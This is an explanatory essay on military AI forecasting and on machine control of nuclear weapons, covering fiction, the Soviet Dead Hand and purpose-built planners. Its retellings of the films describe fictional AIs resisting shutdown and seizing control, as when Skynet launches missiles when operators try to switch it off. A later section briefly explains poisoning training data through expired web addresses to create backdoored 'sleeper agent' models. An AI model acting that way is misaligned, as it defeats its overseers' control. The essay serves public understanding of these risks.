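# Purpose-built AI or general language models for military forecasting, and machine control of nuclear weapons

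## What military forecasting systems do and how they differ from language models

Armed forces have used software to support their decisions since the 1970s. A state that wants machine help with a high-stakes calculation, such as whether a missile is in flight or how likely a neighbour is to attack, can now build a system for that purpose or use a general language model. A purpose-built system is software designed, trained and tested for one bounded task. A general language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a large model trained on broad text and other data to answer almost any request. Some people think the purpose-built system is safer because its builders can test it on the one thing it does. Others think a general model with specialised tools attached is more useful and no more dangerous.

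The debate over military AI is hard to follow because people use "AI" to refer to many different systems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review military systems called AI, from facial recognition to drone swarms to office software, and conclude that an objection to one does not always apply to another. They recommend naming the specific system and its use.

### Four jobs

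Suppose a satellite registers a burst of heat over a rival's missile base. From that point on, machines could do four quite different jobs.

The first task is to detect a missile launch. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet says that American missile-warning satellites carry one sensor that scans the earth continuously and another that stares at chosen areas, and that they send both raw infrared data and detected events to the ground. Software then applies fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result, according to *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024). A real launch need not be an attack. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a study of the American missile-warning rules of 2011, Hayes (2026) reports that one warning base handles six to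 twenty missiles in an uneventful shift. Operators therefore have to distinguish launches from background signals, such as aurora and solar glare, and then decide whether each launch is a threat. For a strategic attack, they look for agreement between satellites and radar, which sense the same object in unrelated ways.

Forecasting, by contrast, means estimating how likely an attack is in a given period, such as the current month, before anything has been launched. No sensor measures that likelihood, so a forecaster has to infer it from deployments, troop movements and other events that tended to precede past attacks. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes such "predictive analytics" as one use of AI in nuclear command and control, which comprises the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects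 attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

Recommending means ranking possible actions. While the heat over the missile base is still unexplained, software might propose getting the bombers into the air or waiting for the radar. Detecting, forecasting and recommending all count as decision support as long as a person formally makes the choice.

Deciding means releasing the weapon or holding it back. In a 2025 statement that Mishra and Reiner quote, US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The phrase means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out.

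Most real systems do only one of the four jobs, whereas Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, does all of them by itself. A program that recognises rocket plumes, for example, produces no output about whether to fire back.

### How a purpose-built system works, and how it goes wrong

Missile-warning software follows rules written by its developers. These rules are predictable and can be inspected, and Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have long preferred this kind of software. However, SIPRI points out that developers must keep extending the rules as situations change.

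People who build conflict forecasters usually fit a model to past cases, because nobody can write down rules for when fighting will break out. In one public example, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), the builders chose the inputs in advance, including each place's geography and its history of conflict and protest (*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, 2025). A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model reproduces past events from those inputs as closely as it can. The fitted model then takes the newest data and returns a number for each square on a map, such as the chance of deadly violence there in a given month.

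Such a model can learn only from cases whose outcomes are already known. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), an entry in a VIEWS forecasting contest, gives the example of a forecaster in October 2017 who wants to predict violence in December 2018, fourteen months later. The model learns from pairs that match the conditions in one month with the violence fourteen months later. The last complete pair starts in August 2016, because the outcomes for later months are not yet known. Training only on known outcomes also lets the builders test the model fairly, since they can hold back later months, compare its forecasts with what happened, and count the errors.

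A fitted model does badly when the situation differs from the data used to build it, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. It can also rely too heavily on the previous year's pattern. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reproduces a VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many. The forecast looked much like the previous year's map with the edges blurred. This example covers one border over six months and is presented alongside another model that predicted 8 squares, so it doesn't show how often VIEWS errs.

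No large nuclear attack has ever happened, so builders have to use simulations instead of past cases, and those simulations contain guesses about the enemy. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme over objections of this kind. As the security scholar Jon Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Parnas argued that nobody could write the software without assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy could change some of those weapons on the day of battle.

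### How a language model works, and how it goes wrong

A language model is first trained on a simpler task, with far more data. In this stage, called pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm does this by reducing an average penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

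Developers then tune the model on human preferences. People rate or compare its answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical score) makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they liked. The finished model takes in and produces free text. Given the sensor log from the missile base, it could, unlike VIEWS, summarise the log, give a figure for the chance of attack, list the options and draft an order, all in the same fluent prose.

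Language models' fluency makes their errors harder to spot. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of training. For pre-training, the paper compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, given an equal number of each. It proves that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly double its error rate in sorting them. Skill at finding patterns does not help with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. The location of an obscure missile brigade is presumably the same sort of fact.

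Tuning reduces some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues think others persist because of how developers grade their models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. The researchers suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, answering then earns an average of *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9.

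*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model, however well trained, will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They are right, but such a program is a narrow system that is reliable because it declines nearly every question.

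A commander needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about three such days in ten. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning can also be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. One likely reason, given in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

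GPT-4 is several generations old, so its charts are not conclusive evidence of how current models behave. The loss of calibration may also be avoidable, since the SHS paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But testers can check a model's percentages on those questions because there are thousands of them. Questions like "Will they attack this month?" are too rare for that kind of check, which is as much a problem for a purpose-built forecaster as for a language model.

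### A forecast does not say what an outcome is worth

A commander given a perfectly accurate probability would still not know what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a missile in an infrared image as well as estimating next month's risk. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

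Lindsay uses the example of an umbrella. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it. Someone who minds a soaking five times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. Someone who minds a soaking only twice as much should take it when the chance is above one in two. Two people can therefore make different choices from the same forecast without either being wrong.

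American missile warning involves a judgement of this kind. The same infrared satellites feed two warning networks. One serves troops in a regional war, where missiles arrive within minutes, and its commanders have accepted more false alarms in exchange for faster warnings. The other warns national leaders of a strategic attack, where the 2011 instruction allows "little room for error". In the passages Hayes quotes from it, the trade-off between speed and false alarms is adjustable, but false reports can never be eliminated. Data about rockets can't settle the right balance, because it also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, which is little if troops run to shelters needlessly but could be far greater in a needless nuclear alert.

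People can sometimes make the judgments in advance, provided they can spell out "if X, then Y" and have plenty of data for recognising X. Goldfarb and Lindsay think logistics often meets both conditions. Automatic targeting may have a clear goal but poor data, so they expect a machine to hit the wrong things. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but no agreed goal, which calls for people and machines together. Strategy and command lack both, so Goldfarb and Lindsay leave them to people. A decision to launch nuclear weapons surely belongs with strategy and command. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), a longer treatment, concludes that heavier reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

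A warning program returns an estimate, and an officer decides how to weigh the possible outcomes. When a language model recommends getting the bombers off the ground, its answer already contains some trade-off between a false alarm and a lost air fleet. Unless the officer spelled out that trade-off in the request, it came from the training text and from the people who rated answers, few of whom were likely thinking about bombers. Making the model's predictions more accurate would not correct a poor trade-off learned this way.

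### Two separate choices

A system can be narrow or general, and it can advise or decide. These are separate choices, and real systems combine them in different ways.

| | Advises a person | Decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built system** | Missile-warning software; the image recognition of Project Maven | Drones and other weapons in fully automated engagement modes |
| **General language model** | A generator of military simulations built on DeepSeek's model | Language models that play national leaders in research simulations |

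Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by using neural networks to pick out targets in surveillance data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes both Maven and the simulation generator, which researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China developed. People who call narrow systems safe forget the top right cell. Lindsay notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes, and researchers at the Australian National University, in a paper submitted to the UN's disarmament office, treat automated self-defence as a separate problem from software that informs leaders considering force. The bottom right cell contains laboratory exercises rather than weapons. A system can also move from the left column to the right without any change to its code if the people in charge stop checking its advice, a habit psychologists call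 automation bias.

The rows also overlap. Many products that start-ups and larger companies sell as military AI are general models with some further training on military data. According to SIPRI, this fine-tuning is attractive because it takes far less data than pre-training, so a developer can specialise an existing model at fairly low cost. The resulting product has a narrow purpose, but it still takes in and produces free text, and it can still hallucinate. Training it on more military facts does not reliably reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which simple fine-tuning on new information lowered the rate of hallucination at first and raised it later.

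Other products combine several kinds of system. One is MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that Ukraine has used. According to the company's description, which Wood and colleagues report, it runs one set of models on images and another on text, sends alerts under rules that its users write, and accepts questions in plain English. An officer could ask it about the heat over the missile base and get a one-sentence reply. If the reply were wrong, the fault might lie in the image model, the alert rule or the sentence itself, and the officer would have to work out which.

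## Machines in charge of nuclear weapons in fiction and in the Cold War

Four stories from the 1960s to the 1980s supply most of the images people bring to the debate over machines and nuclear weapons. In each, a government builds a machine for national defence, gives it power over nuclear weapons, and then cannot easily take that power back. In the same decades, the United States and the Soviet Union were building real systems that did some of what the fictional machines did.

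### Four fictional machines

The idea of a doomsday machine is older than the films. On American radio in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described a set of hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). A country close to defeat could halt an invasion by threatening to set them off. The strategist Herman Kahn explored an automatic version in 1960.

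In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), Soviet leaders want a deterrent that costs less than an arms race, so they bury bombs that will poison the whole planet if sensors detect a nuclear attack. They make the device automatic because an enemy might doubt that any person would order the end of the world. Cold War strategists compared this sort of commitment to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, which works only if the other driver sees it. The Soviet leaders are waiting to announce the device at a party congress, so nobody in Washington knows about it when a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack. The attack sets off the device, as its builders intended.

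*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, is about a computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. In the film, the president hands over control because a computer cannot panic or act in anger. The engineers seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can disable it, which also prevents them from disabling it themselves. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Its builders wanted Colossus to prevent war, and it concludes that it must rule humanity to do so.

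*WarGames* (1983) opens with a surprise drill in which a missile officer refuses to turn the launch key. Officials find that about a fifth of the crews failed to launch, and they replace the crews with WOPR, a computer that simulates nuclear wars all day to find the best plan. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into it and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR makes no distinction between the game and a real war. It first shows a false Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters, and then searches for the codes to launch real missiles. The staff cannot unplug it, because the silos are set to launch if NORAD goes silent. WOPR stops only after it has played every version of the war and found no winner.

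*The Terminator* (1984) describes Skynet in only a few lines. It is a defence computer, connected to everything, that comes to regard all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains how it became able to do this. The company behind Skynet first fits its computers to bombers, which then fly without crews and have a perfect record. Congress then funds Skynet, and the military removes people from strategic defence. When the operators see that the system has become self-aware, they try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack against them.

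Skynet, Colossus, WOPR and the doomsday device are all purpose-built defence systems. Colossus and WOPR can hold a conversation, but nobody built them to answer general requests, as a chatbot does. The films therefore give no reason to think a narrow military system is safer than a language model. The doomsday device is the narrowest of the four, with one trigger and one response, and it does the most damage. But the writers gave the other three machines abilities that no narrow system has, so the films are poor evidence about how real narrow software fails.

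The stories are better at explaining why a government would give up control. Their officials want a threat that enemies will believe, a decision-maker without emotions, missiles that fire when ordered, or wider use of a technology that has worked perfectly so far. None of these reasons is foolish, and real planners have had versions of most of them.

### Air defence and automated war games

The American air-defence network SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) went into service in 1958 and ran until the early 1980s. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to about two dozen centres, where computers combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators picked out aircraft on their screens with light guns, and officers decided which were hostile and what to send against them. The computer then calculated a course to the target and could steer a fighter along it through the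 plane's autopilot. By about 1960 it could also guide BOMARC anti-aircraft missiles, some of which carried nuclear warheads, but only after people had decided to fire them.

SAGE's designers had planned for bombers. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, the year before the first SAGE centre opened. SAGE had no defence against missiles, so even if it worked as designed, it left the United States open to the larger threat.

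The nearest real counterpart to WOPR's continuous war games was a research system at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that works for the US military. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) traces the system to a 1978 complaint from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, about the two ways analysts studied nuclear strategy. Games between teams of people were realistic, but no one could properly rerun them with one thing changed, because the players remembered the first game. Computer models could be rerun with new numbers, but they left out human behaviour, so an analyst could test the effect of more missiles but not of a more cautious Soviet leadership.

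RAND replaced the teams with programs. A Red Agent played the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent played the United States, a third program played everyone else, and a simulation moved the forces. Each superpower agent had several levels, modelled on a real chain of command, and the top level of the Blue Agent stood for the president and the National Security Council. Developers wrote the agents as human-readable rules that also ran as code, according to *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985).

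When events in the game activated the top level, it assessed each theatre of war, decided how far to escalate, and picked a war plan, in that order. It could escalate because it was losing, or because it was winning faster than expected and could pursue larger aims. Before acting, it ran two "look-aheads". The system saved a copy of the game, played the next several days with the old plan, restored the copy, and did the same with the new plan. If no plan gave an acceptable result, the exercise ended with a message that none was suitable.

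In a look-ahead, the agent played against its own model of the enemy. RAND's staff wrote several American characters called Sam and several Soviet ones called Ivan. One Sam put avoiding nuclear war above everything else. An Ivan whose model of Sam was docile would forecast an easy war, and would revise the model if the real Sam fought back. Shukiar notes that an agent could also overreact and settle on a model more extreme than the real enemy.

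Nothing connected this system to any weapon, and people could take over at any level of command. It also had an advantage over the language models that now play national leaders in research simulations: when the Red Agent escalated, an analyst could find the rule responsible. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reports that the discipline of writing such rules could change basic ideas about escalation and de-escalation. But the rules were still American experts' guesses about Soviet leaders, and nobody could test them against a real Soviet decision to start a nuclear war. (The Soviet Union had a computer model of its own, RYAN, meant to forecast an American attack.)

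### What Washington took from *WarGames*

*WarGames* influenced American policy on computer security rather than on launch authority. Nearly every account of this relies on one journalist, Fred Kaplan, author of the cyber war history *Dark Territory*. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. According to MEL Magazine's account, which draws on Kaplan, Reagan described the plot on 8 June 1983 at a White House meeting where nobody else had seen the film. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Reagan was told that the problem was much worse than he thought.

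Vessey had given the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan (2016) names Latham as the main author of NSDD-145, the directive that followed in 1984. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes its call for a "comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers. The directive also put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computer networks, including private ones. The law barred the agency from spying on Americans, and Representative Jack Brooks of Texas got Congress to override the directive.

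Latham had once been an NSA analyst, which may help to explain why the directive that followed Reagan's question about the film gave the NSA more power. Reagan had asked about the teenager who breaks into the computer. The directive did not address the other half of the plot, in which officials give a computer the power to launch because their crews hesitate.

### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was building a system close to the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Officially called Perimeter but better known as the Dead Hand, it went on combat duty in 1985. The Soviets built it because they feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation.

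Perimeter was one of several ways to deliver a launch order in that situation. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" when early warning detected an attack. This command enabled command posts to transmit a launch order, but they then waited for one from Moscow. If a post lost contact with the leadership and had positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, it could issue the order itself.

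Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build the system, and sets out its logic as a chain of conditions:

1. Has a senior official switched the system on? If not, it stays dormant.
2. Do seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory?
3. Do any links to the General Staff's war room still work? If so, and if perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down.
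4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. Does that person launch?

If the person did, "command missiles" would take off from hardened silos, fly over the country and broadcast the launch codes to the surviving forces. American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 without at first seeing anything unusual in it. Blair (1993) reconstructs the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the first public account of the system. The General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Blair wrote that in a war the local crews might have no part in the launch.

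The historian P. D. Smith was struck by how closely this matched Kubrick's film. In *the dead hand* (Smith, 2009), he quotes Dr. Strangelove's description of a computer linked to sensors for heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity.

The United States had most of the same parts, including command missiles and seismic and radiation sensors, but Thompson reports that it never joined them into one system, for fear of accidents. Instead, it kept officers in the air with the means and authority to order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Blair points out that American commanders could act in much the same circumstances as Perimeter, after losing contact with national leaders and detecting signs of nuclear explosions at home. Both countries had decided in advance to let someone far down the chain of command start an all-out retaliation, but the Soviet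 Union relied more on machines to establish when the conditions for it had been met.

### Who makes the last decision

Witnesses disagree about whether Perimeter needed a person for the final step. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the system. He said there was "no need for anyone to push a button", although the system stayed off except in a crisis. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon. Nine months later Viktor Surikov told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it was never built.

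Most of the other evidence supports Surikov. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985, and that the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, describes a memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official in charge of the Soviet defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. He probably would not have complained if such a system had been running. Podvig thinks the system could operate automatically in the 1980s but that the Soviet Union did not operate it that way, which fits most of the testimony. This would explain what Korobushin said, but it conflicts with Surikov's claim that the trigger never existed.

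The question came up again in September 2026, when the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published documents about a command bunker under the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Many reports said that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. Podvig replied that the system had never been off and that Russia had upgraded one of its several reserve command posts. One of Perimeter's developers, the retired general Viktor Khalin, has written that the modernised system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person gives the final order in automated mode, while in automatic mode the leadership switches the system on and the launch follows once the conditions are met.

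Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, says there is an enormous difference between a person and a machine launching the weapons, because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig thinks the difference is fairly small in this bunker. If the plan is to launch when a red light comes on, he asks, does it matter whether an officer sees the light and turns the key or a wire carries the signal to the lock?

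Podvig is probably right about how much the officer can check, and Khodorkovsky about the value of hesitation. An officer deep in a mountain who has lost all contact with Moscow has almost nothing to check the panel against. The officer might still refuse to launch. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." But such a refusal would come from conscience or doubt, and if the panel looked the same, it would be no more likely during a false alarm than during a real attack.

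People have more information to judge by earlier in the sequence. In the 1970s the command centre of the Soviet missile forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, reports that only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Because it was peacetime, most of the officers evidently thought a mistake was more likely than a war. Podvig sees the danger of automation in this earlier stage, where people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command, and where both Russia and the United States already use some automation.

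### Was it meant to prevent a hasty launch?

The strongest argument for Perimeter is that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". When American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected to have 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate would be under pressure to fire at once. Yarynich told Thompson that with Perimeter, the leader could switch on the system and wait, and nothing would follow if the radar had picked up a flock of geese. Explosions on one's own soil are also much easier to confirm than distant launches.

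If so, the secrecy makes more sense than it does in *Dr. Strangelove*, because the people the threat was meant to influence were in Moscow. But Yarynich himself once called it utter stupidity to keep the system secret from the enemy it was supposed to deter, according to an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) by David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand.

The argument also depends on Soviet leaders trusting the system, and Surikov doubted that they did. He said that knowledgeable officials did not believe Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first. Korobushin denied any plan to strike first but said that his forces had prepared to launch while American missiles were still in the air. He said that sending the decision from Moscow to every launch site took 13 seconds. Podvig holds that the main Soviet plan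 since the early 1970s had been to absorb an attack before retaliating. Perimeter may well have made waiting easier. The evidence that its builders intended this comes from two men's recollections, and no Soviet leader is known to have waited because of it. Advocates of an American Dead Hand have nonetheless revived the argument.

### Is Skynet the right comparison?

Officials now cite the films when denying that they are building similar systems. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the journalist Joshua Keating recalls that several people at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, assured him that they were not building Skynet. A former head of US Strategic Command has said the same about WOPR. Keating finds broad agreement that people should keep control over nuclear use.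 Every former commander he spoke to wanted a person in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the principle in 2024.

Keating thinks the comparison misleads because it directs attention to a machine that seizes the weapons. Militaries are adding AI to other parts of the nuclear system, where it identifies threats and suggests options, and a president may have less than 30 minutes to act on what it produces. Keating questions how reassuring it is that a human makes the launch decision if all of that person's information comes from AI. Even without a machine rebelling, a bad input or an officer who trusts a wrong answer would be enough for this to go wrong.

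Stories about machines rebelling also leave out the danger of speed. Keating borrows an example from the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre. In 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones index fell 9 per cent within minutes, before traders understood what was happening. If two rivals each used AI to interpret the other's moves in a crisis, they could escalate in the same way, even if every program worked as designed.

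The danger may also start before any missile is launched. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article in The New Republic, describes what the Pentagon calls "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles on the ground. It argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a launch and identify targets. A false forecast could lead a country to attack a nuclear power that had no intention of firing, even if people approved every step. The article shows that the military is interested in such tools, but not that any of them has yet led a government towards such a strike.

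Others think Skynet is still a useful warning. In Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues for laws to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, because armed forces adopt AI for its speed and the same reasoning can extend to nuclear weapons. Hunt also reports a less familiar motive from Edouard Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI. Harris thinks governments are less likely to give AI control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones, but that a government afraid of being fooled by AI-made fakes might hand over its nuclear arsenal if it believed a machine would be better than people at spotting them. Similarly sensible-sounding reasons persuade the officials in *Colossus* and *WarGames*.

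Belyakov's memorandum and Khalin's article are the best evidence for Hunt's side because they show that delegating the launch decision is a real option that serious people have wanted. Keating better describes what armed forces are doing with AI now, but his complaint applies more to *The Terminator* than to the other films. In *Dr. Strangelove* the machine never rebels, and for much of *WarGames* the danger is that experienced officers will believe a false attack on a screen. An official who promises not to build WOPR is usually promising that no computer will have the power to launch. That promise would not have helped the NORAD officers in the first half of *WarGames*, who still made the launch decision themselves and nearly fired because of what the computer showed them.

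## The case for purpose-built military systems

If officers will act on what a computer shows them, one remedy is to build a system that can show only a few things and test it thoroughly on those. Researchers who object to military use of commercial AI models argue for this, as do companies that want to sell the armed forces an alternative.

### The researchers and the companies

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) examine the use of foundation models, a category that includes general language models and similar models for images, for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. The three conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems" from commercial models. They ask governments to find out whether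 military-only models would be more accurate, and they concede that such models would still make mistakes.

The companies are more confident. Smack Technologies, which two former Marine special operators founded in 2024, says it builds models for "either deterring WWIII or winning it if necessary". It announced $32 million of investment in March 2026, and Reuters reported a further $61 million round in August (*Pentagon pressure drives Smack’s funding round*, The Star, 2026). Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* also quotes people from webAI, IntelliGenesis and the investment firm AIN Ventures, all of whom have a product or an investment to promote. Some of the companies' claims are predictions. Knight (2026) reported in *AI JOE* that Smack expected its models to surpass Claude "soon" at planning and executing operations, which implies that they had not yet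 done so.

Sherman Williams, the founder of AIN Ventures, told Defense One that the new companies "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" but are adapting open-source models for classified work. Khlaaf and colleagues would object to these products because an adapted model keeps whatever it learned in its original training, and they argue that attackers can get around any later tuning.

### Testing the outputs and tracing the data

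Khlaaf and colleagues want armed forces to test AI as engineers test other safety-critical equipment, by checking whether it meets a "scoped and falsifiable claim". For example, the claim might be that missile-warning software misses fewer than one in a thousand launches of a certain type. Testers can try to disprove this, and if the software detects all of 3,000 test launches, they can be 95 per cent confident that the claim is true, provided the tests resemble real launches.

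A claim like this is much harder to write for a system that answers almost any request. The Pentagon does test general models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), evaluators gave each new version of Claude prompts that imitated real uses and compared the results with those of other models and people. But 3,000 good answers about supply routes are little evidence of how the model would answer a question about enemy intentions. A narrow system has fewer kinds of output to check, although it can still meet situations its testers did not anticipate.

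The researchers' other main concern is where the training data came from. Military and safety-critical engineering requires traceability, which means documenting everything that went into a system. Nobody can do this for the text and images that commercial developers collect from the web. An attacker can take advantage of this by planting misleading examples where developers will collect them. Carlini and colleagues, whom Khlaaf and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker can buy an expired web address that a dataset still lists and change its content. The attacker might want to create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or image appears. Developers also have people rate a model's answers, and a hostile rater could reward bad ones.

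A purpose-built system can avoid much of this if its builders collect their own data and record who supplied it. But traceable data can still be poor, as Khlaaf and colleagues' own example shows. They blame three Israeli targeting systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, for contributing to many civilian deaths in Gaza through error-prone predictions, and note that none is a foundation model. The Israeli publication +972 put Lavender's error rate at nearly 10 per cent, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*. Khlaaf told the outlet that the data included things like membership of a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member in it, which is not good evidence that someone is a fighter, even when its source is known.

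### Training a planner on simulated battles

Markoff, Smack's chief executive, thinks general models are the wrong kind of system for planning an attack, because such a plan depends on exact timing. Suppose two missiles must arrive together. One flies 600 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour, which takes 45 minutes, and the other flies 300 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, which takes 20. The second must launch 25 minutes after the first. In the operations Markoff has in mind, planners do this for aircraft, ships and sensors from all over the world, and each weapon must hit within ten seconds of its planned time. He says staff now need three or four days to plan one wave of attacks.

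A language model can write a plan that sounds convincing but has missiles arriving at different times when they should arrive together. Markoff told Defense One that models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space, and that a planning system should do them. He was talking about a language model working alone, and defenders of language models reply that a model can pass the calculation to a specialised program.

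In Cerebral Valley's interview *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, Markoff explains how Smack trains its system. The company starts by choosing one planning problem, because a simulation of everything that could happen in a world war would be too large to build. Staff then interview people who have done that kind of planning and turn what they learn into rules for the simulation, which also models the physics of aircraft, weapons and sensors.

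The simulation produces a sort of film of the battle. Experts watch it frame by frame and mark what would never happen and why. The staff then correct the scenario and run it again. Once they have a good scenario, which Markoff calls a seed scenario, they can change its details to make "thousands and thousands" of variations.

The planning model then trains on these battles by reinforcement learning. It produces a plan, the simulation works out the result, and a formula turns the result into a score. An algorithm adjusts the model so that choices leading to high scores become more likely. This can take a very large number of trials. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training.

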